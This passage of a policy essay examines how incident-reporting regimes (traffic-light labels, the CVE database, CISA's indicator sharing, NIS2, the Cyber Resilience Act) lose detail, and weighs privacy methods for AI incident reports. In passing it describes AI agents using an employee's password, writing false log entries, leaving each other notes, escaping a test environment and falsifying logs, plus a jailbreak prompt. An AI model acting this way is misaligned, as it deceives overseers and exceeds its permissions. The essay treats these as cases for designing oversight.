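Labels also cause losses when an analyst combines reports. If she draws on one GREEN report and one AMBER report, she has to mark the summary AMBER or leave out the AMBER material. If she wants the summary to reach a wide audience, she will leave that material out, and her readers may never know it existed. An official who hears something at a RED meeting can't put it in a minister's briefing.

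The labels have no legal force of their own. They work because a team that ignores them will stop receiving information. They limit only who may see a document, whereas the Frontier Model Forum's agreement also limits what the recipient may do with it.

### More records than NIST can process

*2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that new CVE records for the year passed 100,000 in November. The CVE system nearly lost its funding in April 2025, when the government's contract with MITRE, which runs it, was about to expire. CISA extended the contract at the last minute.

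The NVD has had a backlog since early 2024. In April, NIST (2026) admitted that it had been unable to clear the backlog, partly because submissions kept increasing. It moved unprocessed records from before 1 March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled", except for flaws on CISA's list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes NIST's Harold Booth, who told a conference that month, "Our ability to keep up is just not there."

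Readers of these records have lost information, although nobody deleted anything from them. If no one adds the product's standard name, a hospital's scanner may fail to match a public record to software the hospital uses. NIST has also stopped routinely scoring a vulnerability's severity when the organisation that issued its CVE number has already done so, according to The Hacker News (2026). That organisation is often the product's manufacturer, so users lose a second opinion from a body with no commercial interest in the product.

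Severity scores are a crude summary. They run from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.1, so this year's 100,000 flaws can receive at most 101 different scores. The score also leaves out whether criminals are using the flaw and whether a particular organisation is exposed to it. Abdullahi recommends that security teams check both before deciding what to patch first.

The database can also pass on false reports. According to Constantin (2026) in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*, the software company JFrog found that an AI had invented 54 of 55 flaws from a single source. The invented flaws still reached the government's database, and one received the maximum severity score of 10. A regulator that accepts AI incident reports from the public should expect the same problem. Poireault (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* that NIST asked in August for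 ideas on modernising the database.

### Automated Indicator Sharing

CISA launched Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) in 2016 to help organisations warn each other about attacks within seconds. It is free and voluntary. Participants' computers exchange indicators, such as an internet address that attackers have used or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general has reviewed the programme repeatedly, so the figures on the information shared through it are unusually good.

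DHS OIG's *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020) describes how indicators get separated from their context. CISA's system holds back any free text that might contain personal information until a person checks it. The other fields go out immediately, with the withheld ones marked "under review". CISA also hides the source's identity, and it can declassify an indicator from a classified report while keeping the background classified.

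A participant might therefore receive a suspicious internet address with no explanation. If the address belongs to a cloud company that hosts thousands of legitimate websites, blocking it could do more harm than the attack.

The inspector general asked 44 participants for their views, and 17 replied. Eleven said the indicators lacked the context they needed to decide what to do. Six had to add information from elsewhere, and five found the programme effective or helpful. The number of indicators CISA shared grew from nearly 180,000 in 2016 to more than 4 million in 2018.

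The review attributed the problem mainly to a lack of contributors rather than to the privacy checks. Only 2 of 188 participants shared any indicators in 2017, and 9 of 252 did in 2018, partly because their staffs were small. But the review didn't measure how much useful text the checks delayed or removed, so they may have mattered more than it suggests.

CISA agreed with all four recommendations, which covered recruiting contributors, upgrading the system, outreach and hiring. DHS OIG (2022) still found limited progress on quality. In March 2022 CISA began attaching its own opinion score to each indicator to help participants filter out false alarms.

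The 2024 review found that the number of participants had fallen from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, and the number of indicators by 93%, according to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*. Most of the fall in indicators happened because one federal agency stopped contributing over unspecified security concerns about moving data from its own system into AIS. CISA had also stopped promoting the programme in May 2022, and the inspector general did not find out why.

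CISA accepted both 2024 recommendations, to recruit and retain participants and to track costs, and promised an evaluation by July 2025. CISA didn't mention performance metrics in its reply, so the inspector general left that issue unresolved.

The next review, DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), seems at first to show a recovery:

| Year | Participants | Indicators shared |
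|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

But a single company supplied 89% of the indicators in the public collection in 2024 and 83% of those in the federal one. Without that company, the total would have been about 1.5 million, only modestly above the 2023 total.

The 10.3 million is also too high as a count of different indicators. It adds the public and federal collections together, and the company put about 4.4 million indicators into each, presumably the same ones. Counting them once leaves fewer than 6 million. The 2018 figure also double-counts, because the federal total already included the indicators shared with private companies, according to the 2020 review. Adding two trade repositories' totals would cause the same error.

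None of the volume figures would have reflected the complaint from 2020. A million addresses with explanations could easily be more useful than ten million without them, but CISA's count can't show whether the addresses came with explanations.

### The law that protects sharing

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share indicators with the government or each other. It also exempts what they share with the government from public records requests and limits regulators' use of it to take action against them.

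The law expired at the end of September 2025. Congress has since revived it with short extensions, the latest of which runs to 11 December 2026, according to DiMolfetta (2026), *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*. Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, reports that the House version of the annual defence bill would renew the law for ten years, but the Senate version would not. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, wants limits on officials' contacts with social media companies in return for his support.

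The uncertainty doesn't seem to have done much damage so far. Michael Daniel, who leads an association of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that he hadn't seen "too much change", though the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting to share. Companies may expect Congress to keep renewing the law.

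AIS lost more than half of its participants between 2020 and 2022, while the law was fully in force. Legal protection alone evidently wasn't enough to keep them, just as a non-punitive atmosphere wasn't enough to get the Army's pilots to file reports.

### Anonymised totals under NIS2

Two EU laws provide for some of this information loss. The first, the NIS2 directive, covers organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and health. When one has a significant cyber incident, it must send its national CSIRT or another national authority an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and usually a final report within a month of that notification.

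Article 23 then requires each member state to send ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, a summary every three months that includes "anonymised and aggregated data" on incidents, threats and near misses. Every six months, ENISA reports its findings to two groups of national officials and response teams.

Suppose a flaw in hospital scheduling software causes one outage in each of nine countries. Each country adds one incident to the health sector total in the summary it sends ENISA. ENISA may notice that health incidents are up by nine, but it can't tell from the summaries that the hospitals all used the same software.

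The directive does provide a way around the summaries. If an incident concerns two or more member states, the national team must promptly send details to the other states and ENISA. This works well for an attack that visibly crosses borders, but less well for nine outages that each look local, because somebody has to notice the connection before the duty to share details can help.

NIS2 is still ahead of California's AI law in one respect, because its summaries include near misses. Organisations report near misses voluntarily, so ENISA can't assume that a quarter with few reports had few near misses.

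### Permission to hold a report back

The second law, the Cyber Resilience Act, covers products with digital elements, from phone apps to industrial controllers. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting and severe security incidents (NCSC Ireland, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). Article 14 gives them 24 hours for an early warning and 72 hours for a fuller notification. For a flaw, the final report is due 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available.

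Manufacturers file notifications through a single platform run by ENISA. Each one goes to ENISA and to one national CSIRT, which passes it to the CSIRTs in other countries where the product is sold. National CSIRTs may also share some of the information with the authorities that enforce the rules, according to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

Article 16 allows two exceptions:

- *Delay.* In exceptional circumstances, the receiving CSIRT may wait before telling other national teams, for as long as security strictly requires. It must immediately give ENISA its reasons and say when it will pass the notification on.
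- *A reduced version for ENISA.* In "particularly exceptional" circumstances, ENISA itself learns only that a notification exists, what kind of product it concerns, the general nature of the attack, and that there are security grounds for withholding the rest.

The manufacturer can trigger the second exception by indicating that attackers have used the flaw only in the receiving CSIRT's country, that sharing it would harm that country's essential interests, or that sharing it would itself create an imminent high risk. If ENISA thinks the flaw threatens the whole EU market, it can recommend, but not require, that the CSIRT release the full notification. A separate European Commission legal act covers when CSIRTs may withhold notifications.

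These rules for withholding are better than most in AI reporting. The reader knows that something is missing and why, and under the first exception also knows when it should arrive. By contrast, METR's industry report in May left out details without marking where. The "essential interests" ground is the weakest part, because it could let a government keep a flaw secret while its intelligence service exploited it.

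Six days before the deadline, the single platform still had no published web address, the trade site ComplexDiscovery reported. Companies would have to fill in every form by hand because their own systems couldn't file reports automatically. ENISA advised them to wait if the platform was down. The platform would not accept voluntary reports at first, so anyone reporting a near miss would have to contact a response team another way. ComplexDiscovery also reads the law as allowing fines only from December 2027, which gives manufacturers little reason to hurry before then.

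### A list worth stealing

While legislators were negotiating the Cyber Resilience Act in 2023, dozens of security experts objected in an open letter that it would give many government agencies a running list of unpatched flaws. Criminals and spies would want to steal that list, and some governments might want to use it themselves.

The risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of readers. If each of 27 national teams independently has a 2% chance of leaking a flaw before the patch is ready, there is a 42% chance that at least one will (1 − 0.98²⁷). Keeping the details with one team for two weeks can therefore be sensible.

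On the other hand, the law covers only flaws that attackers are already exploiting, so at least one attacker knows about each of them. Secrecy can still stop other attackers from exploiting them, but it also stops the next victim from defending itself. A hospital can protect itself without the attack code if it has the product's name, a temporary measure such as disconnecting the server, and a sign to look for in its logs. Even this short version carries some risk, because the product's name gives attackers a hint about where to look, but the risk is usually much smaller than with the full report.

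AI has probably made long embargoes harder to justify. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI is measurably changing how fast people discover and exploit flaws. If the chance of an attacker independently finding a particular flaw were 1% a week, it would be about 6% over a 45-day embargo. If AI tools raised the weekly chance to 10%, the chance over the same embargo would be about 49%. AI can also help manufacturers write patches faster, which would allow shorter embargoes.

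### When there is no patch

An embargo on a software flaw normally ends with a patch, but a flaw in an AI model may not have one. Suppose a certain style of prompt gets a model to explain how to make a toxin in 40% of attempts. The developer retrains the model and the rate drops to 5%, until somebody finds a new wording. Publishing the prompt becomes safe at no obvious date. CERT/CC's 45-day deadline would put pressure on the developer, but when it expired the public might get a working prompt and no defence against it.

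That is a reason to keep the prompt itself secret for longer, and perhaps for good, but not to delay telling a regulator, because a complete fix may never come.

When a developer does have a fix, it can often install it faster than a software company could. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can add a new filter for every user in an afternoon, so it doesn't need to withhold the details afterwards to protect customers who are slow to update. But the developer can't recall copies of a model that anyone can download, and a flaw in them may remain usable for years.

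CVE-style numbers would also be harder to assign. A developer can change a hosted model without changing its name, and the same prompt may work one day and fail the next. Two researchers could then report the same weakness without anyone being sure it was the same. Incidents are easier to number because each happens at a particular time and place.

The security argument also covers much less of an AI incident report than of a software flaw report. In the invented incident from the beginning, an attacker could use the exact commands and the place where the agent found the password. The model version, the suspected change in training and the computing bill that exposed the agent would be of little use to an attacker but very useful to another developer. Knowing that agents leave each other notes, as they did on the message board that OpenAI's staff saw in May, also mostly helps people who want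 to stop them.

Some AI incidents involve ordinary software flaws, such as the one that let OpenAI's agents out of their test environment in July. A CERT can handle such a flaw as usual, with an embargo, a patch and a CVE number. The CVE record would describe the flaw but have no field for recording that an AI agent had searched for it.

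## Ways to protect the source and keep the detail

CERT/CC gives a manufacturer the technical details of a flaw and later gives the public a shorter account, so it doesn't need one version that is safe to give everybody. An agency that receives AI incident reports could do the same. It could also keep the original report accessible, ask the reporting company more questions, or use mathematical methods to publish totals that reveal little about any one company.

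These are the main methods that need only rules, not special technology:

| Method | What it protects | What it preserves | Whom the company must trust | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different versions for different readers | trade secrets, reputation | full detail for at least one reader | whoever holds the fullest version | it leaks, or a version omits what its readers need |
| Sealed originals | the whole record, until someone opens it | the whole record | whoever can open it | nobody opens it, or someone alters or destroys it |
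| Going back to the reporter | the reporter's name, if the agency uses a code | facts that nobody wrote down | the agency | people forget, leave or refuse to answer |
| A reason for every redaction | the redacted passage | the fact that something is missing | whoever reads the reasons | the reasons are vague, false or too revealing |
| Limits on punishment | the reporter's legal position | the whole report | regulators and courts | companies report in order to escape blame |

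### Several versions of one report

Kolt and colleagues call the first method "differential disclosure". Under their proposal, a developer would tell only the government how it builds and uses its models, including its data, computing power and training methods. It would also share information about risks, safeguards and incidents, including near misses, with other developers and independent experts. Only developers that contribute information would receive any.

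One proposal would remove the developer's name from some damaging reports before competitors and outside experts read them. The government would normally get the name, provided it could keep the information secure. The proposal acknowledges that a reader may still recognise the developer from the tests it ran.

In the invented incident, the government would get the engineer's whole note. Other developers would learn that some company's coding agent had used an employee's password and written a false log entry. But the engineer's guess that a change in training had caused the behaviour describes a training method, so it might go only to the government, even though other developers are the ones who could check whether a similar change had affected their own agents.

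Kolt and colleagues recognise that the categories overlap but don't give a precise rule for separating them. An agency could probably handle most such cases by passing on the suspected cause in general terms, such as "training that rewarded finishing the task at any cost".

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) suggests dividing reports by purpose, with different versions for the public, a researcher trying to reproduce the incident, and a court. The paper draws on 23 experts from universities and industry. It concerns attacks on AI agents, but much of it also applies to agents that misbehave without an attacker.

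### Keeping the original and the reporter within reach

An investigator may need an agent's messages, its written reasoning, every tool it used, and everything it read from or wrote to its memory. Few agencies would want to receive all of this for every incident. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore separate the evidence a company should keep from the part it should disclose. The company could keep the evidence under seal, and an agency could open it if, for example, a second company reported something similar.

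Sealed records have to be kept long enough to investigate attacks that are discovered late. The EU AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, but according to the paper, that period may end before anyone recognises an attack that built up gradually in an agent's memory.

The company could send the agency a cryptographic hash of the logs, a short string that a standard formula computes from a file, to prove later that it hasn't changed them. Changing one character of the file produces a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the logs from the hash. If OpenAI had filed a hash of the old server's storage before rebuilding it in July, METR could have checked that a preserved copy was unchanged. But a hash can't bring back a deleted file or show that the logs were accurate, since a compromised agent may falsify its own logs before anyone hashes them.

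The easiest way to recover a missing fact is often to ask the source. NASA can't do this once it returns a pilot's contact details, but an AI agency could keep a way to contact its sources for longer. In the reporting template from Sidhu and colleagues, the agency gives each initial report an ID, which the company repeats in later reports on the same incident. The agency could use the same ID to send the company questions, even after removing the company's name from the analysts' copy. Some whistleblowing systems already do something similar by giving each source a codename for collecting messages.

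Suppose an analyst has three incidents under "deception of developer controls" and wants to know whether the companies' own monitoring caught any of them. With the incident IDs, she can ask about each one in a short message. She should ask soon, because the engineer who knows the answer may leave, and a lawyer may reply instead.

### Saying why something is missing

When someone sues a US federal agency for withheld records, the agency usually has to give the court a list of what it withheld and the legal ground for each item. Lawyers call this a Vaughn index, after a 1973 case. A company could likewise list what it withheld from an incident report and mark the reason for each item with one of a few standard codes, such as trade secret, security, personal data or legal privilege.

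The codes would help even readers who never see the missing passages. For instance, if 40 of 50 reports omitted the suspected cause because of legal privilege, legislators would know which protection to offer.

The reason given for a redaction can help identify the company. For example, "Removed to protect the design of our own chips" would narrow California's five hypothetical companies to two. Readers also can't tell whether the reason is honest unless someone independent has read both the redacted and unredacted versions, as METR did for Anthropic's sabotage report.

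### Limits on punishment

To protect companies that report, Kolt and colleagues suggest safe harbours modelled on those in environmental and financial regulation, with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. They warn that a duty to disclose test results can deter developers from testing rigorously, so safe harbours might also encourage better testing.

Other proposals combine safe harbours with wider reporting. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes extending the EU's reporting duty for high-risk systems to every type of incident and protecting companies that disclose them. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025) suggests that India's telecoms industry protect those who report in good faith from liability and reward them with access to anonymised industry data.

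Denmark's air traffic controllers have a duty to report and protection from punishment. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that an EU aviation regulation also combines the two.

Deciding how far the protection should extend is harder. A narrow rule would stop anyone from using the report itself against the company but let them use the company's logs, emails and witnesses. Lawmakers would then have to decide whether to protect evidence that investigators found only because of the report. Protecting it could let a company shield a whole scandal by reporting it first, but leaving it unprotected would give the company's lawyer almost as much reason as before to keep the report to two sentences.

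No safe harbour can stop customers from leaving after they read about an incident, so some companies will still want anonymity.

### Adding up secret numbers

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a result from their combined data without showing that data to anyone. For example, if companies A, B and C had 3, 1 and 8 incidents this year and were willing to publish only the total, they could use this method to calculate that total, 12.

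1. Each company privately sends each of the others a random number from 0 to 99.
2. Each company takes its own count, adds the numbers it received and subtracts the numbers it sent. If the result is below 0 or above 99, it adds or subtracts 100 until it isn't.
3. Each company publishes its result. Anyone can add the three results and drop the hundreds.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret count | 3 | 1 | 8 |
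| Random numbers received | 45 + 9 | 62 + 71 | 17 + 30 |
| Random numbers sent | 62 + 17 | 45 + 30 | 9 + 71 |
| Published result | 78 | 59 | 75 |

The published results add up to 212, and dropping the hundreds leaves 12, the correct total. The random numbers cancel because one company adds each of them and another subtracts it. An outsider can learn nothing about B from its 59, since any other count could have produced the same result with different random numbers.

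A can still subtract its own 3 from the total and learn that B and C had 9 incidents between them. If A and B share their counts, they can work out that C had 8.

Abbe, Khandani and Lo proposed this method for banks in *Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures* (2011; journal publication 2012). Banks treat many of their risks as trade secrets, so before the 2008 crisis regulators lacked industry-wide figures that might have warned them. The three researchers demonstrated the method on public figures for property loans at Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo. The number each bank would publish looks like noise, but the three numbers add up to the correct total.

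Running the calculation twice can also produce a concentration index, which shows whether one bank holds most of a risk. Each bank squares its share of the total, and the index is the sum of the squares. The index is 0.2 if five banks hold equal shares and 1 if one bank holds the entire risk.

This index would have missed the problem in the earlier example of five AI developers, where A's incidents rose from 1 to 6 while the other four companies' total fell from 16 to 11. If incidents were spread as evenly as possible among those four, the index would only have gone from 0.225 to 0.232, because A moved from well below an equal share to well above one. It would have been better to ask how many companies' incidents had at least doubled, though somebody has to think of that question before the calculation. Each company would secretly enter 1 for yes or 0 for no, and the regulator would know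 from a total of 1 to start asking questions.

Abbe and colleagues argue that guaranteed privacy removes a company's main reason to lie, but that seems too hopeful for AI, because a high industry total could lead to stricter laws, which every developer might want to avoid. If C entered 0 instead of 8, nothing in the published numbers would show it. Abbe and colleagues accept that the method can't guarantee truthful inputs and call for random inspections and penalties. The privacy guarantee also assumes that the companies follow the steps and don't collude.

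### Fifty real cyberattacks

Researchers at MIT built a system called SCRAM that applies secure computation to cybersecurity incidents. MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments* reported in 2020 that its first run combined 50 incidents from seven large companies. (A later paper from the same group says six.)

Every company said it had blocked unauthorised network ports, yet attacks through such ports caused many of the most expensive losses. This finding is a useful warning, and the companies might never have shared their data without encryption. But the researchers couldn't open the individual records to check whether the defences had failed or the companies had overstated them.

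In *Mind the Gap*, Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues used the system with 25 companies. It gave them totals and counts within bands, such as the number of incidents that cost between $50,000 and $500,000. They couldn't clean the data in the usual way, and the results left it unclear how many incidents fell into each band. Without the separate records they couldn't count the incidents, so for part of their analysis they assumed that 75% of losses were small and 25% large, a split they had seen in other sectors.

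Encryption also doesn't stop the published totals from revealing sensitive information about individual participants, as Magrefty showed for this system in *Advancing SCRAM*, a 2024 MIT thesis. Suppose the results show two incidents costing $5.2 million in total, one between $50,000 and $500,000 and the other above $5 million. Anyone can work out that the larger one cost between $5 million and $5.15 million. The company that had the smaller incident can subtract its own loss and get the exact figure.

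### Questions for a file that nobody else can read

Another approach lets outsiders ask questions of a company's data without seeing it. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes two trials that used software from the non-profit OpenMined. In one, researchers studied whether the video site Dailymotion promoted sexually suggestive videos. They wrote their program using mock data, and Dailymotion approved it and let it run on the real data. The researchers received only the result, which showed that the site didn't disproportionately promote such videos.

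The second trial involved Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). They put a model and a set of biology questions into a secure enclave, a protected environment that ran only the program both sides had approved and issued certificates proving this. The setup would have hidden a secret model from the government and secret questions from Anthropic, though the trial used public stand-ins for both, including GPT-2, a model from 2019. The evaluation took less than two hours, but Beers and Toner note that the largest models would need significant further engineering.

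Neither trial concerned incident reports, but a regulator could use the same approach on sealed logs. For example, it could find out how many companies' agents had used a password they weren't given, without reading any company's logs.

The companies in OpenMined's projects could refuse any question, so Beers and Toner suggest legislation that would require them to allow important research. A company could also delete awkward logs before answering. OpenMined has proposed checks against this, and filing a hash of the logs with the agency early on would also help.

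### Adding noise to a small count

Differential privacy limits what a published figure can reveal by adding random noise to it. The definition in *Bounding User Contributions for User-Level Differentially Private Mean Estimation* (2025) compares two datasets, D₁ and D₂, that differ only in what one contributor supplied. For any set of possible results Y, the publishing method M must satisfy

Pr[M(D₁) ∈ Y] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D₂) ∈ Y]

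A smaller ε gives stronger protection. At ε = 1, no result can be more than about 2.7 times as likely with the contributor's data as without it. A reader who thought there was a 50% chance that the data included a particular contribution could be at most 73% sure after seeing the published figure.

The noise usually comes from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero. Its scale is Δ/ε, where Δ is the most that the protected data can change the count. The standard deviation is √2 times the scale.

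An agency can protect single incidents or everything from one company, and the difference is large:

| At ε = 1 | Protecting one incident | Protecting a company with up to five incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Δ | 1 | 5 |
| Standard deviation of the noise | 1.4 | 7.1 |
| Chance that the noise is no more than 1 either way | 63% | 18% |
| Chance that a true count of 3 comes out below zero | 2% | 27% |

*PriPeARL* (2018) reports that LinkedIn chose the weaker kind of protection for its statistics, which hides any single action by a member. This would hide too little for an AI developer, because a company with five incidents would still noticeably raise the total. *A Neural Approach to Spatio-Temporal Data Release with User-Level Differential Privacy* (2022) notes that protecting everything a person contributes requires much more noise. The same is true of a company.

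Noise of about 7 hardly matters in a count of 10,000 people, but it obscures a count of three incidents. Yearly reports make this worse because each one reveals a little more. To keep a company's total ε at 1 over five years, an agency could use 0.2 a year, but the noise would then have a standard deviation of about 35.

The limit of five incidents per company can also cause an undercount. If a company had twelve, the agency would have to leave out seven to keep its promise. The undercount would therefore be largest for the company that regulators should worry about most.

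NIST considers differential privacy relatively mature and notes that the US Census Bureau has used it successfully, but says a lack of standards makes it harder to use well. For example, a software vendor may promise that nobody can ever identify a person in the data. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) gives NIST's advice on evaluating such promises.

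### How fine should the categories be?

Pustozerova and colleagues recommend that standardised reports use categories instead of narrative text, with enough reports in each category to hide any single report. But the categories must be fine enough to distinguish incidents that matter in different ways. Very rare combinations of categories either identify a company or disappear when the agency adds noise or suppresses small counts.

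Suppose an agency sorts 60 incidents by five kinds of tool and four levels of autonomy. That makes 20 categories, with an average of three incidents each. If it also sorts them by six kinds of harm, there are 120 categories, with an average of half an incident each. Many of the incidents would then be alone in their category. If the agency publishes only categories with at least five incidents, it might have almost nothing to publish.

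New dangers are especially likely to disappear from aggregated reports, because the first incident of a new kind can't be grouped with similar ones to protect its source. When OpenAI's staff first saw agents leaving each other notes, no existing category would have fitted well. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a technology classification written before transformers, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". Omitting narrative is reasonable for a public release, but it would therefore be a bad rule for the regulator's own copy.

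The paper also warns that someone could use false reports to expose a competitor. Suppose the agency publishes only categories with at least five incidents, and company B files four invented reports of agents stealing passwords. If the category then appears with a count of five, B knows that exactly one other report exists, and may be able to guess who filed it. This would be easy in an anonymous scheme, but if the agency knows who filed each report and can ask for the logs, B would be taking a big risk to learn about one report.

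### Choosing a method

Secure computation suits counts and sums that companies won't show even to a regulator. Differential privacy suits large counts that an agency wants to publish, but there are probably too few serious AI incidents for it to work well for individual companies. Narratives need the institutional methods, because adding noise to an engineer's explanation would make it wrong. For most AI incidents, the best choice seems to be to give the regulator a full, named report with limits on its use, keep the original under seal, and give everyone else a shorter version. Regulators could then trace their totals back to individual incidents, as a bank with good data lineage can trace its total lending back to individual loans.

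AI companies and regulators have already tried some ways to protect the source and keep the detail. Examples include the EU's full and public versions of a model report, California's rule on keeping the originals of some redacted documents, and METR's return to OpenAI for more transcripts. Secure computation and differential privacy are used in other fields, but no AI developer or regulator seems to have used either for AI incidents.

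None of these methods can correct a false report. If a company enters 2 incidents instead of 8, secure computation will add the 2 correctly. A hash of a falsified log will only show whether the log has changed since it was hashed. Finding the lie requires evidence that the company doesn't control, such as a victim's records, a whistleblower's account or an inspection.

Missing reports are an even harder problem because there is nothing to check. *Deviant Machines* (2026) uses the criminology term "dark figure" for incidents that never enter the record. A dataset from the research group Transluce put the earliest known activity by misbehaving agents in March 2026, two months before any incident that developers had disclosed, and possibly as early as November 2025. The paper recommends that developers count both contained and uncontained cases. That would help, but developers can count only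 the cases their monitoring detects.
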